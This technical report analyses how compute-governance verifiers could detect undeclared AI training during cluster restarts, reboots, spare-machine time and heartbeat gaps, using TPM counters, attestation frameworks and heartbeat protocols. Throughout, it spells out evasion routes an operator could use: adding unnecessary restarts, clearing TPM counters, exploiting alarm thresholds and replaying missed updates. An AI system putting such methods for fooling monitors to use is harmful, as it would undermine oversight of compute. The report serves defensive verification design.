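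Short restarts therefore protect against undeclared computation much better than the total lost time suggests. If an operator cuts its restarts from 10 minutes to 1, the lost time falls by 90%, but undeclared work that needs a minute of setup has no usable time left.

Relying on a long setup time would be risky, though. The 5- and 10-minute figures come from jobs that occupy a whole cluster, and a smaller job has less to set up. The physical minimum for setup time is also short. Salpekar and colleagues report that a GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte of optimizer state from the host's memory. At that rate, filling the 80 GB of an H100 takes about five seconds.

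Other constraints help the verifier. In Meta's replica system, the healthy GPUs keep their training state in memory while they wait, which leaves little room for other work unless the operator moves that state out. Except for planned stops, the operator also can't predict when a restart will happen or exactly how long it will take. If undeclared work overruns the repair, it delays the declared job and makes the restart look longer.

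The average length of a restart can understate how much time is usable for undeclared computation. In an invented run with the same average of 18.6 minutes, nine out of ten restarts last 5 minutes and the tenth lasts 141. If other work takes 10 minutes to set up, the short restarts are useless for it, but 70% of the total lost time is usable, compared with 46% if all the restarts were the same length. A verifier should record each interval separately and examine the long ones most closely.

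### Spare and removed machines

Setup time hardly matters for a machine that is outside the job for days. The upper bound also excludes such machines, because the job can be training normally without them.

Small clusters keep a large share of their machines in reserve. On the *LLM360 K2* and Lablup clusters, 5% to 6% of the GPUs were in spare servers for the whole run, which is more than the share of time that ByteRobust lost to interruptions.

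Large operators keep proportionally fewer spares but remove many machines. ByteRobust removed machines in 143 incidents during its three-month run. In 128 of them, automatic checks had found a fault. In each of the other 15, the system removed a group of about eight machines on suspicion. If each of the 128 incidents removed one server, and every server removed in the 143 incidents stayed out for three days, the removed servers could together have done about 2×10^23 FLOP. The three days are an assumption based on ByteDance's description of stress tests lasting "several days". Four standby servers could have done another 10^23 FLOP over the full three months. On these figures, the machines outside the job could have done about a third as much computation as would fit in all the restart intervals, and three times the lower European threshold.

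The Lablup server that spent 793 hours in sessions of its own could have done 9×10^21 FLOP in that time. This estimate uses the H100 rate, which is conservative for the server's newer B200 GPUs. The total is more than all 16,384 GPUs of the Llama 3 run could have done during an average interruption.

The rest of the cluster can hide more computation than restarts of the main job. The Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 GPUs in a cluster of about 24,600. Over 54 days, the remaining 8,200 or so could have done 1.5×10^25 FLOP, five times the bound for restarts. They presumably had other jobs to run, and nothing in Meta's paper suggests otherwise. But a verifier who tracked only the main job's restarts would miss this larger source of possible undeclared computation. Each machine needs its own record from the day it enters the cluster, including the time it spends as a spare or under test.

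### Could a verifier notice extra restarts?

An operator who wanted more unverified time could stop the job more often than necessary or leave it stopped longer. In principle, statistics could reveal this. If failures are independent and happen at a known rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 20 for 419 expected failures.

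A verifier who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would become suspicious at about 467 interruptions. An operator who added about 85 unnecessary restarts, for a total of 504 interruptions, would exceed this limit 95% of the time. An operator who added 48 would exceed it only about half the time, and those restarts could hold about 3.5×10^23 FLOP if they were of average length. So even an ideal test could miss more computation than the lower European threshold.

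Real failures aren't independent. A few bad servers can cause many interruptions, as they did at Meta, and one failed restart often leads to another, as on the Lablup cluster. If failures always came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double to about 41, and the alarm limit would have to rise accordingly.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the expected rate of interruptions. Llama 3's training run had 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day, while a later Meta run had 2.3. At the later rate, a run as large and long as Llama 3's would have about 254 interruptions, which is 165 fewer than Llama 3 had, a difference of eight standard deviations. A verifier who used the later run as a baseline would accuse the Llama 3 team of cheating, while one who used Llama 3 would allow the later cluster 165 extra restarts, enough to hide 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

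Other published rates are higher. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on a training system that tolerates interruptions, cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained OPT, an earlier language model, on 992 A100 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, both rates equal 23 or 24 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about six times the Llama 3 rate. Hardware generation, the age of the cluster and the definition of an interruption probably all contribute to the differences.

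The causes of interruptions also change between runs, so they don't settle the matter. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, but only 50 of 678 in the later run, after Meta had dealt with some specific faults and become stricter about isolating bad machines. Interruptions from devices on the servers' internal connections rose from a negligible number to 122. An operator's own history on the same cluster would be a better baseline than another company's, though an operator that expected to be checked could inflate its restarts from the first day.

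The causes of restarts are more useful for checking individual cases. A broken GPU leaves error codes and a part that an inspector can examine. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected Llama 3 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The other 22%, about 92 stops, had causes such as software bugs or timeouts, for which the operator may have little evidence beyond its own logs.

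Manual restarts are harder to test because they have no natural rate and the operator chooses when they happen. In ByteDance's two production runs, engineers restarted the mixture-of-experts model more than four times as often per month as the conventional one. A verifier could ask for advance notice and a reason, and require non-urgent changes to wait for the next failure. ByteRobust already holds such changes for up to 24 hours. These rules would reduce the number of restarts that need checking, but they wouldn't show that a given restart was necessary.

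Longer restarts raise the same problem as additional ones. Adding one minute to each of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions would allow 1.6×10^23 FLOP. If the standard deviation of restart lengths is about equal to their mean, which is a guess, the uncertainty in the mean of 419 restarts is also close to a minute, so the verifier would be unlikely to notice the extra time. The verifier could more easily spot a few very long stops, at least on a well-run cluster. Only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work, so the verifier would have reason to question a similar operator who reported dozens of night-long repairs.

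### Limiting the unverified time

Because honest and unnecessary restarts are so hard to tell apart, a verifier may do better to limit the total unverified time. This fits compute accounting, in which an hour without evidence counts the same whether the interruption was accidental or deliberate.

Suppose an agreement allows 10^23 FLOP of unverified capacity over the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 figures. The run's 16,384 GPUs could perform that much computation in 4.2 hours. The run lost up to 130 hours, so the operator would have to account for about 97% of the lost time with evidence that the verifier accepts. With an allowance of 10^24 FLOP, the requirement falls to about 67%. Spare and removed machines would need their own allowance or have to share this one.

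The same allowance of 10^23 FLOP would run out much sooner on a larger cluster. If 98,000 GPUs stopped for 10 minutes every 18 minutes, with no evidence about any of the stalls, the operator would use up the allowance during the fifth stall, less than an hour and a half after the first one began.

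## Which attestation evidence survives a restart

A restart cannot erase evidence the verifier already holds, but it can make the latest reports out of date and destroy evidence the machine had not yet sent. The loss depends on how much of the system restarts. If only the training program crashes, nearly everything underneath it keeps running. If the server reboots, little survives except its permanent identity, the contents of its disks and a few counters.

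### Restarting the program or its container

In the mildest kind of restart, the training program ends and the operator launches it again on the same machine. The operating system, GPU driver and firmware keep running, so the device keys, existing software measurements and boot counters do not change. The program loses its working memory, including its share of the GPU's memory, and has to load a checkpoint.

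A report on the firmware and driver alone would look the same before and after a restart, so the verifier needs evidence about programs to detect it. MITRE's draft framework, described in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), sorts evidence into three layers: the platform (hardware and firmware), the software images on it, and behaviour at runtime. Runtime sensors record every new process, so a relaunched training program would leave an entry. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) also logs a hash of each program file the system loads.

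Training code is hard for IMA to measure because much of it is in Python. The Python interpreter is a compiled program with a stable hash, but Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss scripts that the interpreter loads at runtime. If an operator changed the training script in a hot update, the log might show only the same interpreter as before.

A container restart can give the verifier better evidence. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and restarting it normally brings back a fresh copy of those files, while the host's operating system and GPU driver keep running. The MITRE framework checks a hash of each container image at boot and again when containers start or stop. If the image includes the training scripts, changing a script changes the hash, and the check fails unless the verifier has approved the new version.

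The digest doesn't cover a checkpoint that the program loads from elsewhere. The framework treats model weights as data, partly because hashing files of more than 100 GB at every boot would take too long. It checks them during decryption instead. The runtime sensors might also miss an undeclared training job that used the approved programs and the usual network connections. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who stays within the expected behaviour will not trigger an alert.

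### Resetting the GPU

A GPU reset restarts the GPU's firmware while the host machine keeps running. The GPU keeps its built-in secret key, and its attestation key should change only if the operator has updated the firmware. The contents of the GPU's memory do not survive in usable form, and in confidential mode the firmware is supposed to wipe them.

The reset also ends the secure session between the host and the GPU. They set up this session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for communication between a computer and its components. The host retrieves the GPU's certificates and signed measurements, and the two establish temporary keys to encrypt their traffic. After a reset, they have to repeat the exchange and establish new keys. A program crash doesn't require this if the driver stays loaded and keeps the GPU initialized.

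New session keys are of little direct use to an outside verifier. The prover owns both ends of the connection, and an undeclared job's data would travel through the same encrypted session as a declared job's. The verifier can't tell that a session has ended unless a component it trusts signs a record of the event.

The verifier can ask for a new GPU attestation report after the reset. In the MITRE framework, this report covers the model, the firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on. Like the H100's report, it doesn't show what the GPU has computed. Spina and colleagues note that evidence about GPU behaviour, such as patterns of memory access, depends on vendors' telemetry, which nobody has standardized yet. So the reports from before and after a reset could match in every measurement, whatever the GPU did in between.

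The required evidence doesn't include a count of GPU resets either. The counters in the host's security chip record restarts of the host, not the GPU, so a GPU reset may appear only in the driver's log, which the operator controls.

The framework makes it harder to pass off one GPU as another. Every GPU in a server must produce its own report, and if one fails, the whole server fails. Each GPU must also answer a nonce that depends on the same inputs as the nonce for the server's processor, so the operator can't attach a report from a GPU in a different server. However, the rules allow GPU attestation to be optional. When it is, the GPU check returns "not applicable" for a server with no GPU present, and the server can still pass. A verifier of training runs would have to make the check compulsory and compare the number of GPUs with the number before the restart.

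### Rebooting the host

A reboot ends every program, container and secure session on the server, along with any runtime monitoring. It also clears working memory, but files on disk remain.

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores software measurements and signs reports about them, called quotes. At each boot, the boot-chain measurements reset to a fixed value, and each stage of startup adds to them. A quote therefore describes only the current boot. If the operator starts a different operating system, uses it for an hour and then reboots into the approved one, the next quote will contain the approved measurements.

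The TPM's counters can reveal the extra reboot. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the chip's specification from the Trusted Computing Group, defines several values for this purpose:

- *Clock* advances while the chip has power. The operator can move it forward, but can't move it back without clearing the TPM for a new owner.
- *resetCount* is the number of TPM resets since somebody last cleared the chip. An ordinary reboot adds one.
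- *restartCount* covers certain other interruptions since the last reset, such as a shutdown command that saves the TPM's state.
- *Safe* is a flag that shows whether the current Clock value might repeat an earlier one.

The verifier needs signed copies of these values. The command described in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)* prints them unsigned, so an operator could substitute other numbers. The command described in Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* returns them with a signature, and a normal TPM quote also includes the Clock and both counts.

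TCG describes an audit feature that makes lost evidence detectable. The TPM keeps a running hash of selected commands so someone can check a log stored outside the chip. An orderly shutdown preserves this hash, but a sudden power failure resets it. A separate counter survives the power failure and rises with every new log, so a missing log leaves a gap in the numbering. A verifier could use boot counts the same way, by requiring a log for every number.

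IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711), which specifies a common format for attestation evidence, defines similar fields. The *uptime* claim gives the seconds since the device last booted, *bootcount* gives the number of times it has booted, and *bootseed* holds a value that the device generates at each boot. If the boot seed differs between two tokens from the same device, the device has rebooted at least once. The difference between their boot counts is the number of reboots.

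These claims can describe a component as well as a whole server, so a GPU could in principle report its own uptime and boot count. That would close the gap left by the TPM if the GPU stores the count where a reset can't erase it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has written a common EAT profile for evidence from different vendors' devices, including those that use SPDM. EAT lets a device leave a claim out, so a verifier who wants boot counts from GPUs would need to require them.

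### Two example reports

Suppose a verifier receives these two reports from the same server. The numbers are invented, each report uses a new nonce, and the times in the first row come from the verifier's clock.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| TPM Clock | 900 h 0 min | 900 h 52 min |
| TPM resetCount | 12 | 14 |
| TPM Safe flag | yes | yes |
| EAT uptime | 5 days | 10 minutes |
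| EAT bootcount | 40 | 42 |
| EAT bootseed | 3f9c | a817 |
| Operating system | approved version | approved version |

Together, the reports prove that the server rebooted twice within the hour, if the verifier trusts the chips that signed them. The uptime places the second reboot at about 14:50. The first happened between 14:00 and the second reboot.

The reports don't record what ran between the two reboots. The approved operating system may have crashed and restarted, or the operator may have installed a firmware update that needed an extra reboot. The server could also have run another operating system and trained an undeclared model for most of the 50 minutes. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, a server with eight GPUs could have done about 10^19 FLOP in that time. Even for the last ten minutes, the report identifies the operating system but not the work the GPUs did.

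The TPM's Clock can't reliably show how long the server was without power. It advanced by only 52 minutes in the hour, but the missing eight minutes could be timer error, because TCG allows the chip's timer to run fast or slow by as much as 32.5%, or nearly 20 minutes in an hour. The operator can also move the Clock forward to cover a period without power. The verifier should therefore use its own clock to limit the length of the gap and use the TPM mainly to detect and count reboots.

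After a crash, the Clock may go backwards. The TPM copies it to permanent storage at intervals, and the specification allows up to 2^22 milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between copies. If the power fails just before the next copy, the Clock resumes from a value more than an hour old. The Safe flag then stays off until the Clock has passed any value it might already have reported. The reset count still shows which report came later.

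An operator could also attack the counter by clearing the TPM, which sets the reset count to zero. The operator could then reboot the server until the count reached a plausible number and move the Clock forward to match. The verifier could guard against this by requiring signatures from a key that clearing the TPM destroys, or by comparing the TPM's count with one from another device.

A reboot can also limit what a valid report covers, as with EAT's *debug-status* claim. One permitted value means that debugging tools, which can let someone inspect or change a running system, have been disabled since boot. An operator could use the tools, reboot with them disabled and then truthfully send that value. A verifier concerned about the time before the reboot would need the stronger value, which means the tools are permanently disabled.

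### Freshness after a restart

The example works only if the verifier knows when the device signed each report. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish this in RFC 9334. The device can add a timestamp, if its clock agrees with the verifier's, or it can sign a nonce from the verifier. Alternatively, a separate service can regularly send all devices a new identifier, called an epoch ID, and each device includes the latest one in its report.

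Timestamps are least reliable just after a reboot, when the machine may not have synchronized its clock. Nonces avoid this problem, but the verifier has to challenge every machine separately. Epoch IDs suit large clusters because one broadcast reaches thousands of machines, but an epoch ID can place a report only within an interval.

All three methods show when the evidence was signed, but the measurements it covers may be days older, as the IETF notes. A reboot can also make recent evidence out of date. If training fails at 14:10, the server answers a new nonce at 14:12, and the operator reboots it at 14:15, the answer is recent and validly signed but describes a boot that has ended. The verifier should therefore request a report after the reboot and record the boot seed or reset count it contains. If a later report has a different value, the server has rebooted again and needs another full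 check.

### Replacing the machine

If a spare server takes over from a failed one, the verifier has to check new certificates, new measurements for the processor and every GPU, and a boot count with its own history. A high count, such as 300, may only mean that the spare is older than its neighbours. If the verifier has tracked the spare since it entered the cluster, a jump in the count since the spare's last report would show that it rebooted while waiting.

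When the old server is removed, its counters go with it. If it returns after several days of stress tests, its reset count will show how often it rebooted while it was away, but even if it never rebooted, it could have done undeclared work during those days.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a way to recognize a GPU without the manufacturer's keys. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to read from different parts of memory, and uses the pattern of delays as a fingerprint. Over six hours under full load, the delays on an RTX 5090 typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error.

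This comparison involved two different products, but a training cluster may contain thousands of GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that timing can distinguish such GPUs. The six-hour test also doesn't show that a fingerprint stays the same after a reset or a power cut. If the fingerprint does persist, a verifier could record it before a failure and compare it afterwards, though an operator who controls the host could refuse to run the test.

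### What the MITRE framework requires

MITRE's framework has explicit rules for reboots. Version 0.9.6 dates from May 2026, and the draft was still open for public review in September, according to Rogers. The framework applies to workloads in a protected environment inside the processor, such as a confidential virtual machine. Software in or next to that environment collects the evidence and compares it with approved values. A publisher then sends signed results to the verifier. By default, the system checks runtime behaviour every 60 seconds.

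A reboot, a crash recovery or a restart of the protected environment begins a new attestation session. The verifier must stop trusting the old session and require a full set of new checks. Messages in each session are numbered in increasing order so that the verifier can reject replayed ones. This numbering restarts after a reboot, so a message from the previous session could have a higher number than the latest genuine one. The publisher's signing key should prevent the verifier from accepting such a message, because the key changes when the publisher restarts and the verifier must confirm the new key before accepting any messages.

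One drawback of restarting the numbers is that a new session looks the same whether the server rebooted once or twice before its next report. The framework's list of platform evidence includes boot measurements, firmware versions and debug status, but no boot counter. Adding the TPM's reset count would be a simple improvement for a verifier who cares about the time between sessions.

If a machine stops reporting, the publisher must issue a failure result after a set time. The framework recommends twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes at the default setting. The verifier also withdraws trust if the publisher goes silent. A failure cancels every earlier statement of compliance for that machine, including any that had not expired. An honest repair that keeps a server offline for ten minutes therefore has the same immediate result as deliberate silence. A reboot of less than two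 minutes might avoid the missed-report alarm, but the new session would still reveal it.

To address stale evidence, the framework requires operators to publish their reporting interval and recommends that statements of compliance expire on a similar schedule. It also recommends on-demand checks, which a verifier could request as soon as a job stops. A client can sometimes resume an earlier encrypted connection without repeating the attestation, and then relies on evidence from the original connection. Spina and colleagues suggest disabling resumption, limiting it to one reporting interval, or asking for the machine's current status before sending any data.

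These rules suit a customer who rents machines from a cloud company better than they suit rival governments. The software that evaluates the evidence runs on the prover's hardware, and normally only its result leaves the machine. This protects the operator's secrets, but the verifier has to trust that software and the processor that protects it. The framework also calls for a public, append-only log of results. Such a log would survive any restart, but it would also not show what the GPUs computed.

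### How much time re-attestation adds

Published timings for NVIDIA's attestation after a reset or reboot are hard to find. The closest available figure is from Alpay and Alpay, who measured about 2.5 seconds for each snapshot of a B200 GPU. Taking a snapshot is a different procedure, so this is only a rough guide to how long checking one GPU might take. At that rate, checking the eight GPUs in a server would take about 2.5 seconds in parallel or 20 seconds one after another.

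Waiting for a scheduled report could take longer than the check itself. With MITRE's default interval, the wait is up to 60 seconds, or 30 on average, and an on-demand check avoids it. The total is then between 2.5 and 80 seconds, not counting response times for the verifier and any outside certificate service.

An extra 80 seconds would lengthen a ten-minute restart by 13% and the median loading time of 31 minutes on Lablup's cluster by about 4%. If each of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run had taken 80 seconds longer, the added time would have totaled 9.3 hours, or 0.7% of the 54 days. The delay matters more for fast recovery systems. Even 20 seconds would add about 70% to the 29-second recovery that *FFTrainer* achieved on 128 GPUs.

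The operator could avoid much of this delay by attesting the machines while they load the checkpoint, unless the checkpoint is encrypted and the verifier withholds the key until the machines pass attestation. A hot update needs less checking because neither the host nor the GPUs restart, but the verifier should still check the new code.

### The five kinds of restart compared

The table applies if attestation is active on the host and its GPUs, and if the GPU driver keeps running when only a program or container restarts. "Session keys" are the keys that protect traffic between the host and a GPU.

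| What restarts | Device identity | Session keys | Software measurements | Memory contents | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | same | same | earlier ones remain; runtime monitoring adds entries | program's working memory lost | TPM boot counts unchanged |
| Container | same | same | host's remain; new check of the container image | container's working memory and temporary files lost | TPM boot counts unchanged |
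| GPU | same | new | GPU's start again; host's remain | GPU memory lost; host memory remains | TPM boot counts unchanged; GPU's own count rises if it has one |
| Host | same | new | all start again | working memory lost; disks remain | TPM reset count rises; MITRE message numbers restart |
| Whole machine, by replacement | different | new | a new set from the replacement | old machine's memory and disks leave with it | replacement has its own history |

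## Heartbeats: what regular signals prove, and what silence means

Reports from before and after a restart don't cover the time between them. Heartbeats, signed messages that a device sends at fixed intervals, are meant to keep such gaps short. Researchers developed the idea for networks of small, cheap devices such as sensors and factory controllers, where a healthy device rarely goes silent. GPU servers regularly go silent for legitimate reasons, so their silence is much harder to interpret.

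### How DARPA detects an absence

*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known design. It protects against an attacker who captures a device, opens it and extracts its secret keys. With those keys, the attacker could sign convincing reports for as long as the network trusted them. The protocol relies on how long such an attack takes. Opening a chip and reading its contents can take several hours to several weeks, and the device must be switched off or disconnected for much of that time.

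Each device has its own signing key, a reliable clock and a list of all the other devices. The protocol then works as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, every device creates a heartbeat containing the round number, the time and its identity. It signs the heartbeat and broadcasts it to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour checks the signature and the time, records the heartbeat in a log and passes it on.
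3. A device ends the round when it has heard from all the others or when a time limit expires. It counts any device it has not heard from as absent.
4. Later, the verifier sends a signed request with a nonce. Every device returns its signed log, and the verifier compares the logs.

An attacker who has extracted a device's key can sign the heartbeats that the device missed, but by then those rounds are over and the other devices have already recorded its absence.

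If all the logs match and contain every heartbeat, no device was away long enough for an attacker to capture it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in the logs doesn't prove a capture, since device failures, lost messages and network partitions also cause gaps. They accept these false positives because they care most about never missing a real capture.

DARPA considers three adversaries: one that can only infect devices remotely, one that can only capture them, and one that can do both. The third could use malware to set back the clocks on all the other devices, so that they would still accept a late heartbeat from the captured one. DARPA therefore needs clocks that software cannot change. It does not cover attacks that read secrets from a running device, for instance through its power use, or attempts to disable the network. It also assumes that at least one device remains uncaptured,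 because nothing can be done against an adversary who captures them all.

In treaty verification, however, the prover owns every server and can open any of them, so it resembles the adversary that DARPA excludes. The verifier would need at least one recorder that the prover cannot tamper with, perhaps one of the network monitors that Cankaya proposes. It would also reduce traffic. In a cluster of 2,048 servers, DARPA's signature-based version would require about 4.2 million signature checks per round because every server checks every other, while a single recorder would need only 2,048.

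A more basic difference between the two settings is that extracting a key requires taking the device offline, while running undeclared computation doesn't. A prover gains from disconnecting a server only if the server's activity would be visible while connected. Heartbeats therefore restrict undeclared work only if they come with some evidence of what the server is doing.

### Variants that lock out a returning device

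*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices. It finds three ways to detect a capture: frequent heartbeats, frequent changes to a shared secret, and attestation so frequent that a captured device must miss a round.

The protocol from Ammar, Washha and colleagues, in *slimIoT* (2018), combines frequent attestation with changing secrets. All devices share a secret nonce. Twice in each attestation period, the verifier broadcasts a new random value, and every device calculates

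new nonce = hash(old nonce, random value)

Each nonce depends on the one before, so a device that misses an update cannot calculate any later nonce. It then cannot decrypt the verifier's requests until the verifier gives it new secrets.

Ammar and colleagues' protocol protects against some lost messages. The verifier sends each update and later reveals the key that authenticates it. A device that misses the key can derive it from the next one, but a device that misses the update itself cannot recover this way. In the worst case of a simulation with 50 devices, most of them moving, seven healthy devices at first appeared compromised. Five recovered by deriving the missed key, and two remained false positives.

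*SeCA*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues, has each device keep a heartbeat count in a protected part of its processor. The count rises at agreed times while the device is online, and it forms part of the key that authenticates the device's messages. If a device misses one of those times, its count is too low, and the other devices reject its messages. The method works only if the heartbeat interval is shorter than the time an attack takes. It also assumes that an attacker who has extracted the device's secrets still can't correct the count, which is a weak assumption because anyone with a clock can work out the right value.

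Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when clocks disagree. In a network of 30 devices, they set the heartbeat interval to 60 seconds and shifted the clocks of five devices by 90 seconds. The network soon classified all five healthy devices as physically compromised.

In a GPU cluster, the lockout would stop a server that has been away from rejoining the job unnoticed, giving the verifier a chance to demand a full set of new reports. But the operator would need the verifier's help after every repair that took a server offline. A prover that controls the network could try to get around the lockout by recording the updates a server missed and delivering them when the server returns. Because slimIoT devices reject late messages, this would work only if the prover had tampered with the server's clock or extracted its keys.

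### Choosing the period and the alarm threshold

DARPA counts a device as absent after one missed heartbeat. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the longest absence that can go unnoticed is

heartbeat period + 2 × clock difference + transmission time

The last two terms are the largest values the network allows. They matter because a device could send one heartbeat as early as the others would accept it and the next as late as possible.

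On a large cluster, an alarm after every missed heartbeat would be impractical. If 2,048 servers each send a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the verifier should receive 5.9 million messages a day. If the network loses one message in 1,000, there would be about 5,900 false alarms a day. If the alarm required three consecutive misses and the losses were independent, there would be about one false alarm in six months. Real networks often lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than that, but three misses is a reasonable starting point.

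Allowing two missed heartbeats lets a server be away longer without being noticed, because the formula now includes three periods instead of one. If clocks differ by at most one second and transmission takes up to one second, a server can send a heartbeat, miss the next two and return in time for the third, having been away for 93 seconds.

The table compares this setting with three others. The fourth column assumes that undeclared work takes one minute to set up, as in the earlier estimate based on ByteRobust's hot updates.

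| Period | Misses before alarm | Longest unnoticed absence | Usable for undeclared work | Alarm during a 10-minute repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 33 seconds | none | yes |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 93 seconds | 33 seconds | yes |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 33 seconds | none | yes |
| 30 seconds | 24 | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | no |

A server that is offline for a ten-minute repair misses about 20 heartbeats. With a threshold of three misses, the alarm goes off 60 to 90 seconds after the server disappears. The later misses show only that the server is still offline. If a 100,000-GPU cluster has a failure every 18 minutes, and each one takes a server offline for ten minutes, the verifier will get 80 alarms a day even if nobody cheats.

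A threshold of 24 misses would prevent these alarms, but it would also let any server disappear for 12 minutes at any time, even if nothing had failed. No threshold can distinguish an honest ten-minute absence from a dishonest one.

Counting only consecutive misses leaves another loophole. A server that sends every third heartbeat never triggers the three-miss alarm, although it could be offline for nearly the whole day. The verifier should therefore also count total misses. This server would miss 1,920 of its 2,880 daily heartbeats, while an honest server on the network described above would miss about three.

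DARPA's heartbeat period has to be short enough that nobody can capture a device between heartbeats. To catch undeclared work, the period has to be short enough that the alarm goes off before the work can be set up. If the alarm requires three misses, the period has to be less than 19 seconds for a setup time of one minute, or 9 seconds for a setup time of 30 seconds. These periods are easy to achieve on a data-centre network, but they only stop a prover from using short absences, not the long ones that honest repairs can explain.

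DARPA also has a compressed version in which each device stores a single flag that records whether any device has ever been absent. This saves a lot of traffic among sensors but would be nearly useless for AI training runs. The Llama 3 run had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day. Even if only one in four took a server offline, and they occurred independently, only about 14% of days would have no absences. On the other days, the verifier would learn only that at least one server had been absent.

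When a GPU cluster's heartbeats stop, it is more useful to treat the alarm as the start of an attestation gap than as an accusation. The verifier can record the last valid heartbeat before the silence and the first one after it, and count the time between them as unverified. Some protocols already wait before treating silence as a sign of an attack. In HolA, described by Ahmadi and colleagues, a missed attestation only starts a series of heartbeats. The network flags a possible capture if the device stays silent for as long as a physical attack would take.

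### Which component should send the heartbeat

The number of alarms also depends on which part of the system sends the signal. The protocols discussed so far are for small devices, and there seems to be no published comparison for GPU clusters, so the following is inference from how the servers work.

If the training process sends the heartbeats, every restart stops them on every server in the job. A ten-minute restart on K2's 60 servers would produce 600 server-minutes of silence, 590 of them from healthy machines. A heartbeat from the process could include the current training step, which would help the verifier while training runs. But if a separate part of the program sends the heartbeat, it might keep arriving after the job has hung. The operator can also change the program, so the verifier can trust the signature only to the extent that its key is protected.

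If the host's operating system sends the heartbeats, only the failed server goes silent, and the 600 server-minutes fall to 10. A reboot still interrupts the signal. A heartbeat from the host is also weak evidence about the GPUs, because a server can be online while one of its GPUs is missing.

The GPU's own security processor, which holds the attestation key, is a better source of evidence about the GPU. It can keep running when a program crashes, and the operator can't forge its signature without extracting the key. But its messages normally travel through the host, so they stop if the host fails. Many servers have a separate management controller that stays on during a reboot and could in principle relay the messages.

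| Sender | Training program crashes | Host reboots | What an arriving heartbeat can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | silent on all servers in the job | silent on all servers in the job | the program, or part of it, is running |
| Host | continues | silent on that server | the server is on and reachable |
| GPU security processor | continues | silent unless another component relays it | that GPU is on and reachable |

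Current chips have some of the necessary parts. SPDM, the protocol used between host and GPU, has included a heartbeat message since version 1.1, as code published by QEMU shows. The message keeps a session between two components alive but doesn't report to an outside verifier. Support for it varies. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM commands for attesting its networking devices, and the heartbeat is not among them.

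A verifier can get much the same effect by sending each GPU a nonce every 30 seconds and requesting a signed report. For 16,384 GPUs, that means about 550 reports a second. The attestation services would have to handle servers with several GPUs, which Gu and colleagues could not test. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support multi-GPU workloads, but by June Intel (2026) listed multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the B200. Supporting a training run across thousands of servers would still require much more than attesting the GPUs in one server.

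Repairs can also make a GPU fail attestation even when it responds on time. An NVIDIA advisory says that diagnostics can permanently switch off damaged memory channels in Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. This is done before a faulty GPU goes back to the manufacturer, so that it can keep working normally. The repair changes the measurements in the GPU's attestation report, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 reject them. The verifier would see a GPU disappear after a fault and return with the wrong measurements, which might also happen with tampering. The two sides need to update their reference values before repaired GPUs return to service.

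### A reachable GPU may not be idle

If the security processor sends the heartbeats, most GPUs would keep signalling through a restart. But they could be training an undeclared model the whole time, and regular heartbeats might give false reassurance because the record would show no gap.

To show idleness, a heartbeat would have to include some measure of work. The simplest would be a counter of operations in the GPU's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in training. The chip would sign the total with each heartbeat, and the verifier would subtract the previous value. An H100 in training performs about 1.2×10^16 FLOP in 30 seconds, while an idle one should perform almost none. A similar counter for data sent to other GPUs would help distinguish a local test from training across many machines.

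If the chip kept the total in permanent storage, the counter could also show how much matrix arithmetic a GPU did while no heartbeats arrived. If a GPU went offline for ten minutes and returned with the same total, the verifier could conclude that it had done none in that time, whereas training would have added about 2.4×10^17 FLOP. The verifier would still have to allow for legitimate diagnostics, and for work lost from the count if the power failed before the chip saved its latest value.

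Current GPUs do not seem to provide such a counter in a form a verifier could trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use. GPUs do keep activity counters, but someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match and whether the nonce is correct. None of these would distinguish an idle GPU from a busy one.

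Monfared and colleagues propose a way to measure a GPU's activity without trusting the GPU or its host. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle based on a fresh random number and times the answer. The puzzle may be a search for an input with a particular hash, a long chain of calculations that must be done in order, or a set of large matrix multiplications. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should take longer. Another test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere is slower. The researchers present these tests as statistical indicators of use, not as cryptographic proof.

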